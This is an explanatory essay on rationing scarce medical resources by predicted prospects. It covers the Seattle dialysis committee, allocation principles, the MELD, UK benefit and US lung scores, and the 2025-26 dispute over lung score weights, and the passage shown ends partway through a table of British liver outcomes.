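# Automated Triage and Scarce Life-Saving Resources: Organ Transplants, Vaccination and Animal Shelters Compared

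## What does it mean to ration by predicted prospects?

Rationing means distributing something scarce according to a rule or method. A medical resource is scarce when there is not enough to treat everyone who would benefit. Rationing can decide who lives when the resource is a donated liver, a ventilator, an intensive care bed, or a dose of vaccine early in an epidemic. Animal shelters face a similar problem when they run out of kennels or money and staff have to choose which animals to keep alive.

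People who allocate scarce life-saving resources often rank candidates by a forecast, such as how long a patient will live without treatment, how long the patient will live with it, or how likely a dog is to find a home. This is called rationing by predicted prospects. The forecast may come from a doctor's experience or from a formula.

### From rationing to automated triage

*Triage in Medicine, Part I* (Iserson and Moskop, 2007) distinguishes three words that people tend to use interchangeably. Allocation is the broadest and implies no shortage, as when a host allocates seats at a dinner party. Rationing implies a shortage and some system for coping with it, such as the cards for gasoline and food in wartime America. *The Ethics of Rationing of Critical Care Services* gives a blunter definition from Mitchell Levy and the ethics task force of the Society of Critical Care Medicine, that rationing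 necessarily means withholding something beneficial from somebody. By that standard, doctors ration every day when they divide their time between patients or skip a test that probably would not help.

Triage is narrower than rationing. According to Iserson and Moskop, it requires at least modest scarcity, a health worker who assesses each patient, and an established plan that determines each patient's priority. Emergency department nurses triage patients routinely, and nearly all of those patients are eventually treated. With livers and ventilators, however, triage means sorting people in need when some of them will go without and may die as a result.

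Military surgeons sorted the wounded by their prospects long before anyone computed a score. Dominique-Jean Larrey, Napoleon's surgeon, wrote of the 1812 Russian campaign that the dangerously wounded should come first, whatever their rank. The British naval surgeon John Wilson argued in 1846 for passing over men who would probably die anyway. A First World War manual went further, saying that a soldier who urgently needed a long operation might have to wait because the surgeons could save a dozen others in the same time. In 1943, when the first penicillin reached North Africa, American military doctors gave it to soldiers with gonorrhea ahead of soldiers with infected wounds, to get men back to duty. All four rules depend on predictions, but of different things: the danger a wound poses, the patient's chance of survival, the number of lives surgeons can save in a given time, and a soldier's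 return to duty.

Automated triage is triage in which a fixed formula or a trained model produces the ranking, whether or not a person can override it. It usually works through an allocation score, a number computed for each candidate that sets the order in which candidates are offered the resource. Ordinary triage is similar in that emergency nurses often follow algorithms too; the Manchester scale, common in British hospitals, consists of 52 of them. Automated triage removes the health worker's own judgement at the moment of ranking. The human choices are made earlier, by whoever wrote the plan and whoever decided to adopt it.

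### The Seattle committee

An episode in Seattle in the early 1960s did much to shape medicine's preference for stated rules. Until then permanent kidney failure was always fatal. Dialysis machines could already clean the blood, but each connection destroyed an artery and a vein, so a patient could have only a few sessions. In 1960 Belding Scribner, a kidney specialist at the University of Washington, solved this with a U-shaped Teflon tube that stayed in the patient's arm. *What Scribner Wrought*, Sanford's legal history of dialysis, reports that the Seattle center that opened in January 1962 had three machines and room for about nine patients.

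The doctors did not want to choose among their own patients, so the county medical society appointed seven volunteers to do it. Shana Alexander (1962) described them in *Life* magazine: a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labor leader and a surgeon, all anonymous. Physicians first screened out medically unsuitable patients and advised the committee to refuse children and anyone over 45. The committee had no other guidelines, and one of the doctors admitted that they had "really dumped it on them."

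The members seriously discussed drawing straws, but instead made a list of factors to weigh, including age, sex, marital status, number of dependents, income, net worth, emotional stability, education, occupation and future potential. They also restricted treatment to residents of Washington State, reasoning that state taxes had paid for the research. That rule eliminated their first candidate, a doctor's wife from a neighboring state.

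Alexander reconstructed one meeting, with five candidates for two places. The committee ruled out a housewife from Walla Walla early because her husband had no money to move the family to Seattle. It passed over a chemist and an accountant, who had the best education, partly on the argument that they had already provided for their families, so their deaths would burden society less. A surgeon on the committee took a small businessman's church work as a sign of moral strength. The committee chose the businessman and an aircraft worker with six children. Alexander concluded that a candidate would do best to father many children, throw away all his money, and fall ill when few other men were dying of the same disease.

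*God Panels and the History of Hemodialysis in America* (Ross, 2012) identifies social worth, meaning a patient's expected contribution to society, as the committee's main criterion, and describes how bioethicists condemned it as discriminatory. The legal scholars David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier, whose 1967 attack Sanford quotes, thought the members were measuring people against middle-class suburban values. The Pacific Northwest, they wrote, was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys." They did not know which selection method was best, but they preferred every alternative they examined to ad hoc comparisons of worth. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Questions of Life and Death*, later scrutiny gave some support to the suspicion of bias, finding that middle-aged, middle-class white men had the best chance of acceptance. John Darrah, the minister, said in 1991 that the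 members had never been conscious of this, but that given who they were, "of course we would tend in that direction."

The committee probably did less of the rationing than its notoriety suggests. Christopher Blagg, a former director of the center, estimates in University of Washington Magazine's *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole* that between 1962 and 1967 the members considered 80 medically suitable cases and accepted 60. The medical rules (age 18 to 45, no diabetes or similar complications) almost certainly excluded far more people than the committee did. Alexander estimated that one in fifty dying kidney patients was suitable. The medical rules were explicit and came from doctors, and they drew much less attention than the committee.

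The episode ended once there was enough money. By 1971 state funds, insurance and donations covered every eligible patient the center received, and in 1972 Congress extended Medicare, the federal health insurance program, to most Americans with permanent kidney failure. Money could not end the shortage of organs in the same way. *The Ethics of Organ Transplantation* (Jonsen, 2012) gives a figure for 1984 of 2,000 donors and some 50,000 people who might have benefited. That year Congress passed the National Organ Transplant Act, which created a national system to distribute organs by medical need under explicit criteria. In *Resource Allocation*, Jonsen and Edwards prefer this approach to Seattle's method but concede that doctors can manipulate a criterion such as "serious need."

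Professional ethics moved the same way. In *Allocating limited health care resources* (2022), the American Medical Association tells physicians to base allocation on urgency, the likelihood and duration of benefit, and change in quality of life, and to disregard social worth. The formulas also became a subject of public debate. According to Stanford HAI's *Voices in the Code*, a notice of David Robinson's book of the same name, patients, surgeons, data scientists and officials spent 2004 to 2014 developing a new American algorithm for offering kidneys.

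Committees still decide which patients get onto a transplant list, usually without the patient in the room. Three physicians who objected to this in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* compared these committees to Seattle's, according to OpenNotes' *JAMA Viewpoint Calls for Greater Transparency in Organ Transplant Selection Committees* (2025).

### Eight principles

Once rules are public, people can argue about which ones are right. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, sorted the usual proposals into eight simple principles under four headings and judged whether each belongs in a just system.

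| Heading | Principle | Main drawback | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating people equally | Lottery | Blind to every difference between candidates | Include |
| | First come, first served | Favors the wealthy, powerful and well connected | Exclude |
| Favoring the worst off | Sickest first | Neglects people who will become sick later, and how well the sickest do after treatment | Exclude |
| | Youngest first | Puts infants ahead of adolescents and young adults | Include |
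| Maximizing total benefit | Save the most lives | Ignores how long each person has lived or would live | Include |
| | Save the most life-years | Ignores who gets the years | Include |
| Promoting and rewarding social usefulness | Instrumental value (priority for people whose work will save others) | Open to abuse in the choice of favored occupations | Include only in some public health emergencies |
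| | Reciprocity (priority for past sacrifice) | Can require intrusive inquiries into people's lives | Include only for irreplaceable people who have suffered serious losses |

The verdicts depend on whether a principle is insufficient or flawed. An insufficient principle leaves out something that matters, and a planner can fix this by combining it with others. A flawed principle counts something that should not matter, such as the money and free time that help a person reach the front of a queue, and it makes any system that includes it flawed too. Persad and colleagues' own proposal, the "complete lives system," combines the lottery, youngest first, most lives and most life-years, and adds instrumental value in emergencies. It gives the best chances to people between roughly 15 and 40. They answer the charge of age discrimination by arguing that everyone who is 65 was once 25, whereas people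 do not pass through different races or sexes in this way.

They also reject the idea that "medical need" can settle the matter without ethical judgment. Facts about a patient's body determine the prognosis, but somebody still has to decide what kind of prognosis should count.

### One liver, three patients

Prospects can mean at least three things. Urgency is how soon a person is expected to die without the resource. Utility, in the transplant sense, is how long the person is expected to live with it. Benefit is expected survival with the resource minus expected survival without it. Suppose one liver becomes available and three patients match it. The figures are invented and give expected survival in months.

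| Patient | Without a transplant | With a transplant | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2 | 60 | 58 |
| Ben | 24 | 108 | 84 |
| Cora | 60 | 120 | 60 |

A surgeon who goes by urgency gives the liver to Ada, who has two months left. One who goes by utility gives it to Cora, who would live longest afterwards, and one who goes by benefit gives it to Ben, who would gain the most. In a lottery, any of the three could get it. Surgeons who follow different rules can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about who should get the liver.

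Choosing by benefit gives the largest total number of months lived. Without a transplant, the three patients would live 2 + 24 + 60 = 86 months between them, and the transplant adds the recipient's benefit to that. The total is therefore 144 months if Ada gets the liver, 146 if Cora does and 170 if Ben does. A lottery yields about 153 on average, so in this example even a lottery gives a larger total than choosing by urgency or utility. Whether the total is the right thing to care about is an old dispute in ethics that this arithmetic does not settle.

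Urgency remains the most widely accepted principle for allocating livers, according to *Liver Transplantation for Hepatocellular Carcinoma*. Ben can wait two years for another liver and Cora can wait five, but Ada cannot wait. If later livers do arrive, treating Ada first could save all three. Persad and colleagues answer that this reasoning fits a temporary shortage. When livers are always short, the liver that later saves Ben is one that a fourth patient does not get. *Benefit in liver transplantation* adds that patients chosen for urgency are extremely ill by the time of the operation, which often shortens their survival after it.

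Writers on transplantation use the word "utility" in several ways. In OPTN's *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution*, a paper from the American organ network, it means the greatest net benefit to the community. *Balancing Outcome vs. Urgency in Modern Liver Transplantation* defines it as the chance of surviving one year with a transplant multiplied by the chance of dying within three months without one. If each patient's risk of death stays constant over time, that product is about 0.64 for Ada, 0.11 for Ben and 0.04 for Cora. So a formula called "utility" can send the liver to the most urgent patient and rank Cora last, even though she has the most utility in the transplant sense.

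The ranking also depends on the forecasts being right. If Ben's expected survival with a transplant were 83 months instead of 108, his benefit would fall to 59 and the liver would go to Cora. Real organ scores rely on estimates of such figures from the records of earlier patients.

### Two questions

None of the six forecasts for Ada, Ben and Cora concerns their jobs, their children or their churchgoing. That avoids what critics most disliked about Seattle, but it leaves open whether anyone may rank people by their prospects at all. The argument for doing so is that a scarce resource should do as much good as it can. The worry is what else that reasoning would justify. Many triage plans let one salvageable patient die so that staff can save several others. In *Triage in Medicine, Part II*, Moskop and Iserson (2007) ask why, if the greater net benefit justifies this, it would not also justify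 killing one healthy person and using the organs to save several patients.

On one view, decisions involve two kinds of considerations, weights and absolute constraints. A weight is the importance a score gives to one consideration, such as waiting time or age, and enough of another consideration can outweigh it. An absolute constraint is a rule that nobody may break, however much good breaking it would do. Many people think the ban on killing for organs is an absolute constraint.

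The other question is whether it matters if a machine does the ranking. In 1963 the Seattle committee turned down a middle-aged Asian-American man because he was over the age limit of 45. He came to a meeting with his lawyer and pleaded for his life. The members were so shaken, Darrah told the Los Angeles Times, that they bent the rule and accepted him. It was the only time they met a patient face to face. A formula with the same limit would have excluded him whether he came or not, along with every other patient over 45, including those who had no lawyer and never learned where the committee met.

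## How do organ scores turn a prognosis into a place in the queue?

Unlike Ada, Ben and Cora, whose forecasts were given, real candidates come with blood tests, a diagnosis and a hospital address, which an organ score has to turn into an order. Three systems in use define a patient's prospects differently. The American liver score measures urgency, the British liver score measures benefit, and the American lung score adds up several considerations, including how far the lungs would have to travel.

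### Urgency: livers in the United States

The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) estimates how likely a patient with a failing liver is to die within 90 days without a transplant. Its developers fitted the current version, MELD 3.0, to the records of American patients on the waiting list, and since July 2023 it has ranked candidates aged 12 and over. Younger children have a separate score. The formula is:

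> MELD 3.0 = 6 + 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 × ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 × (137 − sodium) − 0.24 × (137 − sodium) × ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 × ln(INR) + 11.14 × ln(creatinine) + 1.85 × (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 × (3.5 − albumin) × ln(creatinine)

The symbol ln stands for the natural logarithm. The table explains each input and works out the points for an invented patient, Grace.

| Input | What it shows | Limits | Grace | Points |
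|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | | 6.00 |
| Sex | Corrects for women's lower creatinine | | Female | 1.33 |
| Bilirubin (mg/dL) | A pigment that a healthy liver clears from the blood | At least 1.0 | 4.0 | 6.32 |
| Sodium (mmol/L) | Falls when liver failure makes the body retain water | 125 to 137 | 132 | 2.44 |
| INR | How slowly the blood clots; the liver makes clotting proteins | At least 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.69 |
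| Creatinine (mg/dL) | A waste product that healthy kidneys clear | 1.0 to 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.52 |
| Albumin (g/dL) | A protein that the liver makes | 1.5 to 3.5 | 2.8 | 0.78 |

The points come to about 25.1, which rounds to a score of 25 on a scale from 6 to 40. Under the developers' conversion from scores to risks, a score of 25 means Grace has about a 12% chance of dying within 90 days.

Because the formula uses logarithms, proportional changes count, so bilirubin adds as many points in rising from 1 to 2 as in rising from 2 to 4. The two subtracted products allow for overlap between warning signs, so each missing unit of sodium adds 0.82 points for a patient with normal bilirubin but only 0.49 for Grace, whose bilirubin is already high. Women get an extra 1.33 points because they tend to have less muscle, so their creatinine can look normal when their kidneys are failing. A man with Grace's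 results would score 24. A patient who has had dialysis twice in the past week gets the maximum creatinine value of 3.0. If Grace needed dialysis, her score would rise to 32 and her estimated risk to about 37%.

A patient's place depends on more than the score. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the American rules. According to OPTN, a liver generally goes first to the most urgent candidates at hospitals within a certain distance of the donor, and the order depends on factors such as the donor's age. Patients with sudden liver failure come ahead of everyone with a MELD score. For a typical adult donor, a candidate with a score of 37 in a hospital 400 nautical miles from the donor comes before Grace in the hospital next door.

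Blood tests also miss some dangers. A small liver cancer may hardly change the results, yet it can spread beyond cure while the patient waits. A national review board can therefore grant exception scores. For many cancer patients, these depend on the median score at which people near the donor hospital have recently received transplants. MELD does not account for survival after the operation, so two patients can both score 30 even if one would live 20 years with a new liver and the other only two.

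### Benefit: livers in the United Kingdom

NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that runs organ donation in the United Kingdom, set up a working group in November 2013 to compare ways of offering livers. According to NHSBT's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the group had to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. A year later, the group recommended ranking patients by benefit. The scheme began in 2018 and, according to NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, also replaced regional matching with national matching.

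When a liver becomes available, the computer first removes patients whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kilograms. For each remaining patient, one model then estimates survival without a transplant and another estimates survival with this liver. The difference is the Transplant Benefit Score, and the patient with the highest score comes first. The computer calculates scores to five decimal places and breaks any remaining tie by registration number.

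At its launch the score used 21 characteristics of the recipient and 7 of the donor. The policy in force since October 2025 lists 16 and 6. The recipient characteristics include all the blood tests in MELD 3.0, age, type of disease, previous abdominal surgery and whether the patient is in hospital. For patients with liver cancer, they also include the size and number of tumors. The donor characteristics include age, cause of death and diabetes. Because the score depends partly on the donor, the ranking changes with each liver, and a patient who comes first for one may come tenth for the next.

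Both models cover only the next five years. Each produces a survival curve, which gives the patient's chance of being alive on each day, and the area under the curve is the number of days the patient can expect to live within that period. The maximum is therefore 1,826 days, even for a patient certain to live another thirty years.

This limit changes how benefit is measured. In the earlier example, Ben had the most to gain from the liver and Ada the least. If all three patients live exactly as long as forecast and only the first 60 months count, Ada gains 58 months, Ben gains 36 (60 minus 24), and Cora gains nothing, because she would live five years anyway. Ada, the most urgent patient, moves from last to first. A ten-year limit would put Ben back on top. There is a statistical case for stopping at five years, because longer forecasts rest on fewer records, but the choice of limit still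 determines which of the three gets the liver.

Large parts of the British system do not use the score. "Super-urgent" patients, whose livers have failed suddenly, come first and are ranked by blood group and then by time since registration. Children with a liver cancer called hepatoblastoma and patients who need a second organ, such as an intestine or a heart, also come before the scored list. Livers from donors under 45 who meet certain other criteria must usually be offered for splitting, so that a child can receive the smaller part.

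NHSBT uses a different process for livers from donors after circulatory death, whose hearts stopped before surgeons removed the organs. These livers carry roughly twice the risk of graft failure. NHSBT offers them to the transplant center for the zone where the donor died, which picks the patient. Most centers pick the one with the greatest need. A British patient's chance of a liver can therefore depend on benefit or on urgency, according to how the donor died.

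The score also serves patients with "variant syndromes" badly. These are rarer conditions, such as polycystic liver disease, that can make a transplant necessary while blood tests look fairly normal. To give these patients a share of livers, NHSBT's computer makes a random draw for each liver that reaches this stage, with a 90% probability of choosing the main list and a 10% probability of choosing the variant list, where patients rank by waiting time. The 10% reflects these patients' share of new registrations. The formula meant to find the patient with the most to gain is used only if the draw selects the main list.

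### A mixture: lungs in the United States

The American lung score, the Composite Allocation Score, began in March 2023. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* lists five considerations with these original weights:

- Waiting-list survival, 25%: how long the candidate is likely to live in the next year without a transplant.
- Post-transplant outcome, 25%: how long the candidate is likely to live in the five years after one.
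- Biology, 15%: extra points, in equal parts, for a blood type, antibodies or a height that leaves few donors compatible.
- Patient access, 25%: 20 points for candidates under 18 and 5 for people who once donated an organ themselves.
- Placement efficiency, 10%: points for a short distance between the donor's hospital and the candidate's.

For each consideration, a rating scale converts the candidate's situation into a number between 0 and 1. The computer multiplies each rating by its weight and adds the results. The urgency rating rises steeply as the prognosis worsens. A candidate predicted to lose a fraction x of the coming year gets (25^x − 1)/24 of the urgency points. Someone predicted to lose half the year gets only a sixth of the points, and only candidates closer to death can get more.

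Urgency and post-transplant survival each have a weight of 25%, but the urgency points cover one year and the outcome points cover five. On average, a day of survival on the waiting list therefore moves the score five times as much as a day after the transplant. Even so, the 2023 score gives more weight to survival after surgery than its predecessor did. The earlier score gave urgency twice the weight of post-transplant survival and counted only the first year after the operation.

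The lung score is a sum with no tiers. A British patient on the scored list can never overtake a super-urgent one, however large the benefit, but a lung candidate can make up for a low rating on any consideration with high ratings on others. The weights determine how high those other ratings must be. Suppose two adults, Dora and Eli, are waiting for the same lungs. Dora is forecast to live about 11 weeks and her blood type makes her hard to match, but the donor died far away. Eli is forecast to live about 18 weeks, is easier to match and is waiting close to the donor's hospital.

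| Consideration | Original weight | Weight since May 2026 | Dora's rating | Eli's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | 25 | 23.61 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Post-transplant outcome | 25 | 23.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Biology | 15 | 14.17 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Patient access | 25 | 23.61 | 0 | 0 |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | 15 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| **Dora's score** | **36.5** | **36.1** | | |
| **Eli's score** | **34.5** | **37.6** | | |

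The lungs go to Dora under the original weights and to Eli under the new ones, although neither patient's condition, forecast or location has changed. A perfect rating for distance used to be worth 40% of a perfect rating for urgency, and it is now worth about 64%.

### The fight over five points

The new weights in the table are real, and they caused the largest public dispute so far over the lung score. In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, linked the 2023 score to a rise in lungs offered outside the ranked order. The 2023 score had spread each lung's candidates over more hospitals. Matthew Hartwig, chair of OPTN's Lung Transplantation Committee, told the Board of Directors on November 7 that the number of centers in each ranking had grown by 50% (OPTN, 2025). He added that giving placement efficiency more weight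 could ease the logistics but risked more deaths on the waiting list.

The committee did not reject the idea outright. Its recommendations included a short trial of extra efficiency points, more simulation and a strategy for all organs, according to a summary of its November 13 meeting (OPTN, 2025). But the Board wanted a proposal by November 20. On November 17 the committee looked at simulations of three new distance scales. Under the current score, the first 25 places typically included candidates from 16 centers. All three scales shortened the typical journey by about 100 nautical miles.

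| Option | Weight on efficiency | Centers in the first 25 places | Simulated waiting-list deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale 1: half of the points left by 1,000 nautical miles | 18% | 14 | Stable |
| Scale 2: a quarter of the points left by 1,000 nautical miles | 15% | 14 | Slightly higher, within the margin of error |
| Scale 3: like scale 2, with full points up to 100 nautical miles | 10% | 15 | Starting to rise |

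According to the OPTN (2025) summary of that meeting, HRSA's representatives pointed out that hospitals had received one organ in five out of order the previous year, affecting about 90% of patients on the waiting list, and said that the network now faced lawsuits that drew money away from patients. On this view, a carefully balanced ranking is of little use if the people placing the organs do not follow it.

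Committee members answered that out-of-order offers were already declining without any change to the score. One calculated that working through 20 patients could take 11 hours however close together the hospitals are, because centers have an hour to reply to the first notice and then 30 minutes for each patient. A representative of the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyzes national transplant data, warned that the change could backfire because short patients, who are disproportionately women, and patients with blood type O would lose access, and their hospitals might seek more lungs out of order to compensate.

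Twelve members voted for no change, and no one voted for any of the three scales. The vice chair then asked which scale they would choose if the Board insisted on acting. Nine chose scale 2 with a 15% weight, and three abstained. On November 20 the Board adopted that option as an emergency action, by 30 votes to 2, according to OPTN (2025). The Board took the five extra points proportionally from the rest of the score. Its resolution required public comment after the change instead of before it, and set the change to expire after 12 months unless the Board adopted, amended or replaced it.

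The new weights took effect on May 7, 2026, nearly six months after the vote. OPTN's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* gives their aims as cutting travel, simplifying logistics and improving compliance. HRSA's *May 2026 update* (2026) invited comments until July 3.

Later that month the medical journal *CHEST* published the most detailed outside modeling. Cleveland Clinic's *New Analysis Finds Geographical Differences in Access to Donor Lungs, Transplants* (2026) summarizes the study, which used registry data on 3,917 candidates at 61 centers. Maryam Valapour and colleagues estimated each candidate's pool of compatible donors, giving distant donors less weight, as the score does. Even before the amendment, this pool was about 30% smaller at centers in the West than in the Midwest. The amendment shrank it in every region and widened the gaps between regions.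 When the researchers reran the rankings with the new weights, 23.9% of the candidates previously in the top 10 dropped out of it, and candidates with blood type O and other hard-to-match patients fell further.

These findings show that five points can reorder many patients, but not how many people will die as a result. The number of available lungs stays the same, and each candidate who drops out of the top 10 makes room for another. The committee's simulations, which counted transplants instead of places in the ranking, found little change for blood type O at a 15% weight. Both results can be right, since a patient can lose places in many rankings and still get lungs from a later donor. But that patient may wait longer and be sicker by the time of the operation. Nobody had published a simulation for patients whose antibodies rule out most donors, as the laboratory director Vikram Pattanayak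 pointed out in a comment to OPTN. Donna Appell, writing for people with a rare inherited disease that scars the lungs and causes severe bleeding, explained that the transfusions keeping these patients alive often cause such antibodies.

The comments were heavily against the Board. The Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026), a patient group's campaign page, objected that the Board had overridden a unanimous expert committee and skipped the usual public comment. In a later appeal, the foundation said 17 other patient organizations supported it and quoted the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation, which found that OPTN had shown neither that the problem existed nor that the remedy would work. Infinite Legacy, which recovers organs from donors, told OPTN that efficiency points should not come at the expense of urgency. Neeraj Sinha,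 another commenter, argued that a six-month delay was evidence that there had been no emergency.

The number of comments is weak evidence about public opinion, because many people sent copies of the Foundation's form letter. The procedural complaint is stronger. The Board's summary of its November meeting records that the committee was unanimously uncomfortable with any change, and gives the discussion only a few lines. LifeLink of Florida, which also recovers organs, accepted the Board's right to decide but asked it to explain why it had disagreed with its experts.

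In June, a Board member asked for figures by organ so that the Board could judge the emergency amendment's effects, but HRSA's staff were still building the tool to produce them (OPTN, 2026). When comments closed on July 3, the permanent weights were still undecided. The Board's August 20 agenda included a separate policy on offers made out of order, which was due to go to public comment in September (OPTN, 2026). If the Board does not act, the old weights will return in May 2027.

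### Why data cannot set the weights

Much of this dispute was about facts that better data could establish, such as whether shorter distances make people follow the ranking and how many patients die because of the change. Data can even rule out some options. On the committee's figures, scale 3 shortened the list of centers less than scale 2 did and had a worse trend in deaths, so no one had much reason to choose it.

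The choice between scales 1 and 2 depends on whether total deaths or the effect on children matters more. Simulated deaths stayed flat with scale 1, while scale 2 disadvantaged children the least. A larger simulation would make these estimates more precise, but deciding how many extra adult deaths a given advantage for children is worth would still require a value judgment.

Choosing where the five points came from was also a decision about whose claim should give way. Cutting everything else in proportion was less neutral than it sounds, because urgency had more points than blood type and so lost more. Sinha, who wanted the amendment reversed, suggested that if the Board kept it, all five points should come from the children's 20. Haytham Elgharably and Satish Chandrashekaran, two directors of the lung program at Tampa General Hospital, argued that weighting five-year survival so heavily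 already puts older patients with scarred lungs at a disadvantage. Neither argument depends on a disputed forecast.

OPTN surveyed patients and professionals about their priorities when it designed the score. Such a survey can show what people value on average, but someone still has to decide whose answers to include and whether to follow the average. If most respondents thought that past organ donors deserved no extra priority, that would not prove them right.

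The designers of liver scores also had to choose weights, though their choices are less visible. MELD in effect gives urgency a weight of 100% and survival after surgery a weight of zero. The British score counts a month gained by a patient near death the same as a month gained by a healthier one, and doesn't count any month after the fifth year. Because the lung score's weights are published in a table, patients could see which number had changed and object to it.

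### Who accepts the organ

A computer ranks the offers, and people decide how to respond to them. American organ procurement organizations, the regional bodies that recover organs from donors, must offer lungs in ranked order, as OPTN reminded them when the weights changed. Hospitals can set filters in advance to block certain offers, such as lungs from very far away. Elgharably and Chandrashekaran cited these filters as a reason to leave the weights alone, since hospitals that do not want to fly long distances can already avoid doing so.

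In Britain, NHSBT offers most adult livers to a named patient, whose center has 45 minutes to reply. The surgeon must weigh the risks of this liver against the risks of waiting for another, and the patient must consent. A top-ranked patient can therefore go without a liver because the surgeon judges it too risky, and the offer passes to the next patient. The score also doesn't settle who gets a liver when a super-urgent patient joins the list after another center has accepted it for someone less ill. The super-urgent patient's center has to call the other center and ask for the liver. If the less ill patient already knows about the offer, it stands unless both surgeons agree to withdraw it.

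## Have organ scores saved more lives than the rules they replaced?

Fewer people died waiting for an organ after most of these scores were introduced. The evidence that a score caused the fall is fairly good for American lungs in 2023, weaker for American livers in 2002, and weakest for British livers after the first two years. There is little evidence from any system that patients lived longer overall. Each system moved its whole national list to the new rules on one date, leaving no similar group of patients under the old rules, so researchers have had to compare one period with another or simulate what would have happened.

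### Livers after 2002

Before MELD, American patients who had waited longest for a liver often came first. Some centers responded by listing people who were not yet sick enough to need a transplant, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Liver allocation system lowers death rates* (2007). Mary Austin, Wright Pinson and colleagues at Vanderbilt studied more than 60,000 patients, from three years before MELD was introduced to two years after. Deaths on the waiting list rose at first and then fell overall. Patients also got transplants sooner, and survival after the operation did not change significantly.

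Deaths probably fell only slightly after organ scores replaced the earlier rules. *The Optimum Level of MELD to Minimize the Mortality*, a study of the waiting list in São Paulo, cites a fall of 3.5% in the United States.

European results are mixed. Eurotransplant, the network through which Germany and several neighboring countries share organs, also adopted MELD. *Experience Since MELD Implementation* reports that one-year mortality on its liver list was 20% in 2002–2005 and 10% in 2007. At the researchers' own center it fell from 18% to 10%. But *The Effects of MELD-Based Liver Allocation on Patient Survival* found no significant fall. At the German center it examined, five-year survival after a transplant dropped from 79.9% for 2005 patients to 60.3% for 2012 patients. Patients there had become sicker by the time they received a liver, as one would expect under a rule based on urgency.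 Organs were also becoming scarcer, so MELD may explain only part of the drop.

### Lungs after 2005 and 2023

The United States also allocated lungs by waiting time until 2005, and nearly 30% of candidates died before a transplant, according to *Lung Transplantation in a New Era in the Field of Cystic Fibrosis*. The Lung Allocation Score, the predecessor of the 2023 score, then replaced the queue. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* cites a comparison of 2004 with 2007, in which the median wait fell from almost three years to less than 141 days, waiting-list mortality fell by 31%, and the number of people on the list fell by 54%.

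That last figure makes the 31% hard to interpret. Once waiting time stopped counting, patients had less reason to join early, so the 2007 list had a different mix of patients from the 2004 list. If 31% is the fall in the number of deaths, deaths per listed patient rose by half (0.69 ÷ 0.46 = 1.5). If it is the fall in the death rate, the number of deaths dropped by about two thirds.

Figures for the 2023 score are easier to check. Weiss and Hawkins (2024), in *Lung Continuous Distribution One Year Monitoring Report*, compared the year before the score took effect with the year after. Transplants rose from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years (100 people waiting one year, or ten people waiting ten), and deaths or removals for sickness fell 29%, from 24 to 17. The median distance between the donor's hospital and the recipient's doubled, from 192 to 385 nautical miles, according to HRSA's *Lung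 Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent*.

The death rate fell because fewer people died or were removed from the list, not because people spent more time on it. OPTN (2023) counted 82 deaths or removals in the first six months after the change, against 111 in the six months before, while transplants rose from 1,387 to 1,543. Dividing the transplant counts by the published rates gives about 477 patient-years before the change and 481 after it, so total waiting time was almost the same. The six-month comparison sets a winter against a summer, which may matter for people with failing lungs, but the full-year figures cover every season and show much the same fall.

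Sicker recipients do not seem to have done worse after surgery, at least in the short run. The next official report found the same six-month survival after a transplant as before the change, according to HRSA's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy*. *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies* (Shin, Tunc and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the two-year report in similar terms.

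Independent studies also favor the new score, but their evidence is weaker than it appears. The preprint of *Impact of the Composite Allocation Score* (Kwon, Caboti-Jones and colleagues, 2025) compares patients before and after the change and reports a hazard ratio of 0.73 for waiting-list outcomes, or roughly a 27% lower risk under the new score. It also reports better survival six months and a year after surgery, which the official report did not find. That result is open to doubt because the preprint counts only 2,598 transplants in almost 19 months under the new score, although OPTN counted 1,543 in the first six months alone. The share of recipients treated for organ rejection also fell from 14.5% to 2.6%, which looks more like missing follow-up records than an effect of the ranking.

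HealthDay's *Use of Composite Allocation Score for Lung Transplant Wait List Improves Outcomes* (2025) describes a study in which Mary Raddawi and colleagues at Columbia University compared three periods: before November 2017, when a lawsuit led OPTN to widen the area where it first offered lungs; from then until March 2023; and the first year of the new score. Patients in the latest period were three times less likely to die waiting than those before 2017, according to HealthDay's *Deaths Waiting For Lung Donation Have Dropped Under New Guidelines* (2025). That fall is much larger than the official 29%, but it spans more than five years, during which much besides the rules changed.

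### British livers after 2018

The first evaluation of the British benefit score was favorable. Before 2018, donor livers went to centers by geographic zone, and each center chose the patient by estimated need. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years under the score (p < 0.0001). Survival from the day patients joined the list improved (p = 0.005), and survival after a transplant did not worsen.

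NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, published in October 2025, covers a longer period and is less encouraging. The table shows outcomes one year after adult non-emergency patients joined the list. Each year starts on March 20. The remaining patients left the list for other reasons.

| Year of joining | Died or removed because they got worse | Transplanted | Still on the list |
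|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 11% | 65% | 19% |
| 2015/16 | 10% | 67% | 18% |
| 2016/17 | 11% | 71% | 14% |
| *New scheme begins, March 2018* | | | |
| 2018/19 | 6% | 74% | 16% |
| 2019/20 | 8% | 70% | 19% |
| 2020/21 | 12% | 61% | 20% |
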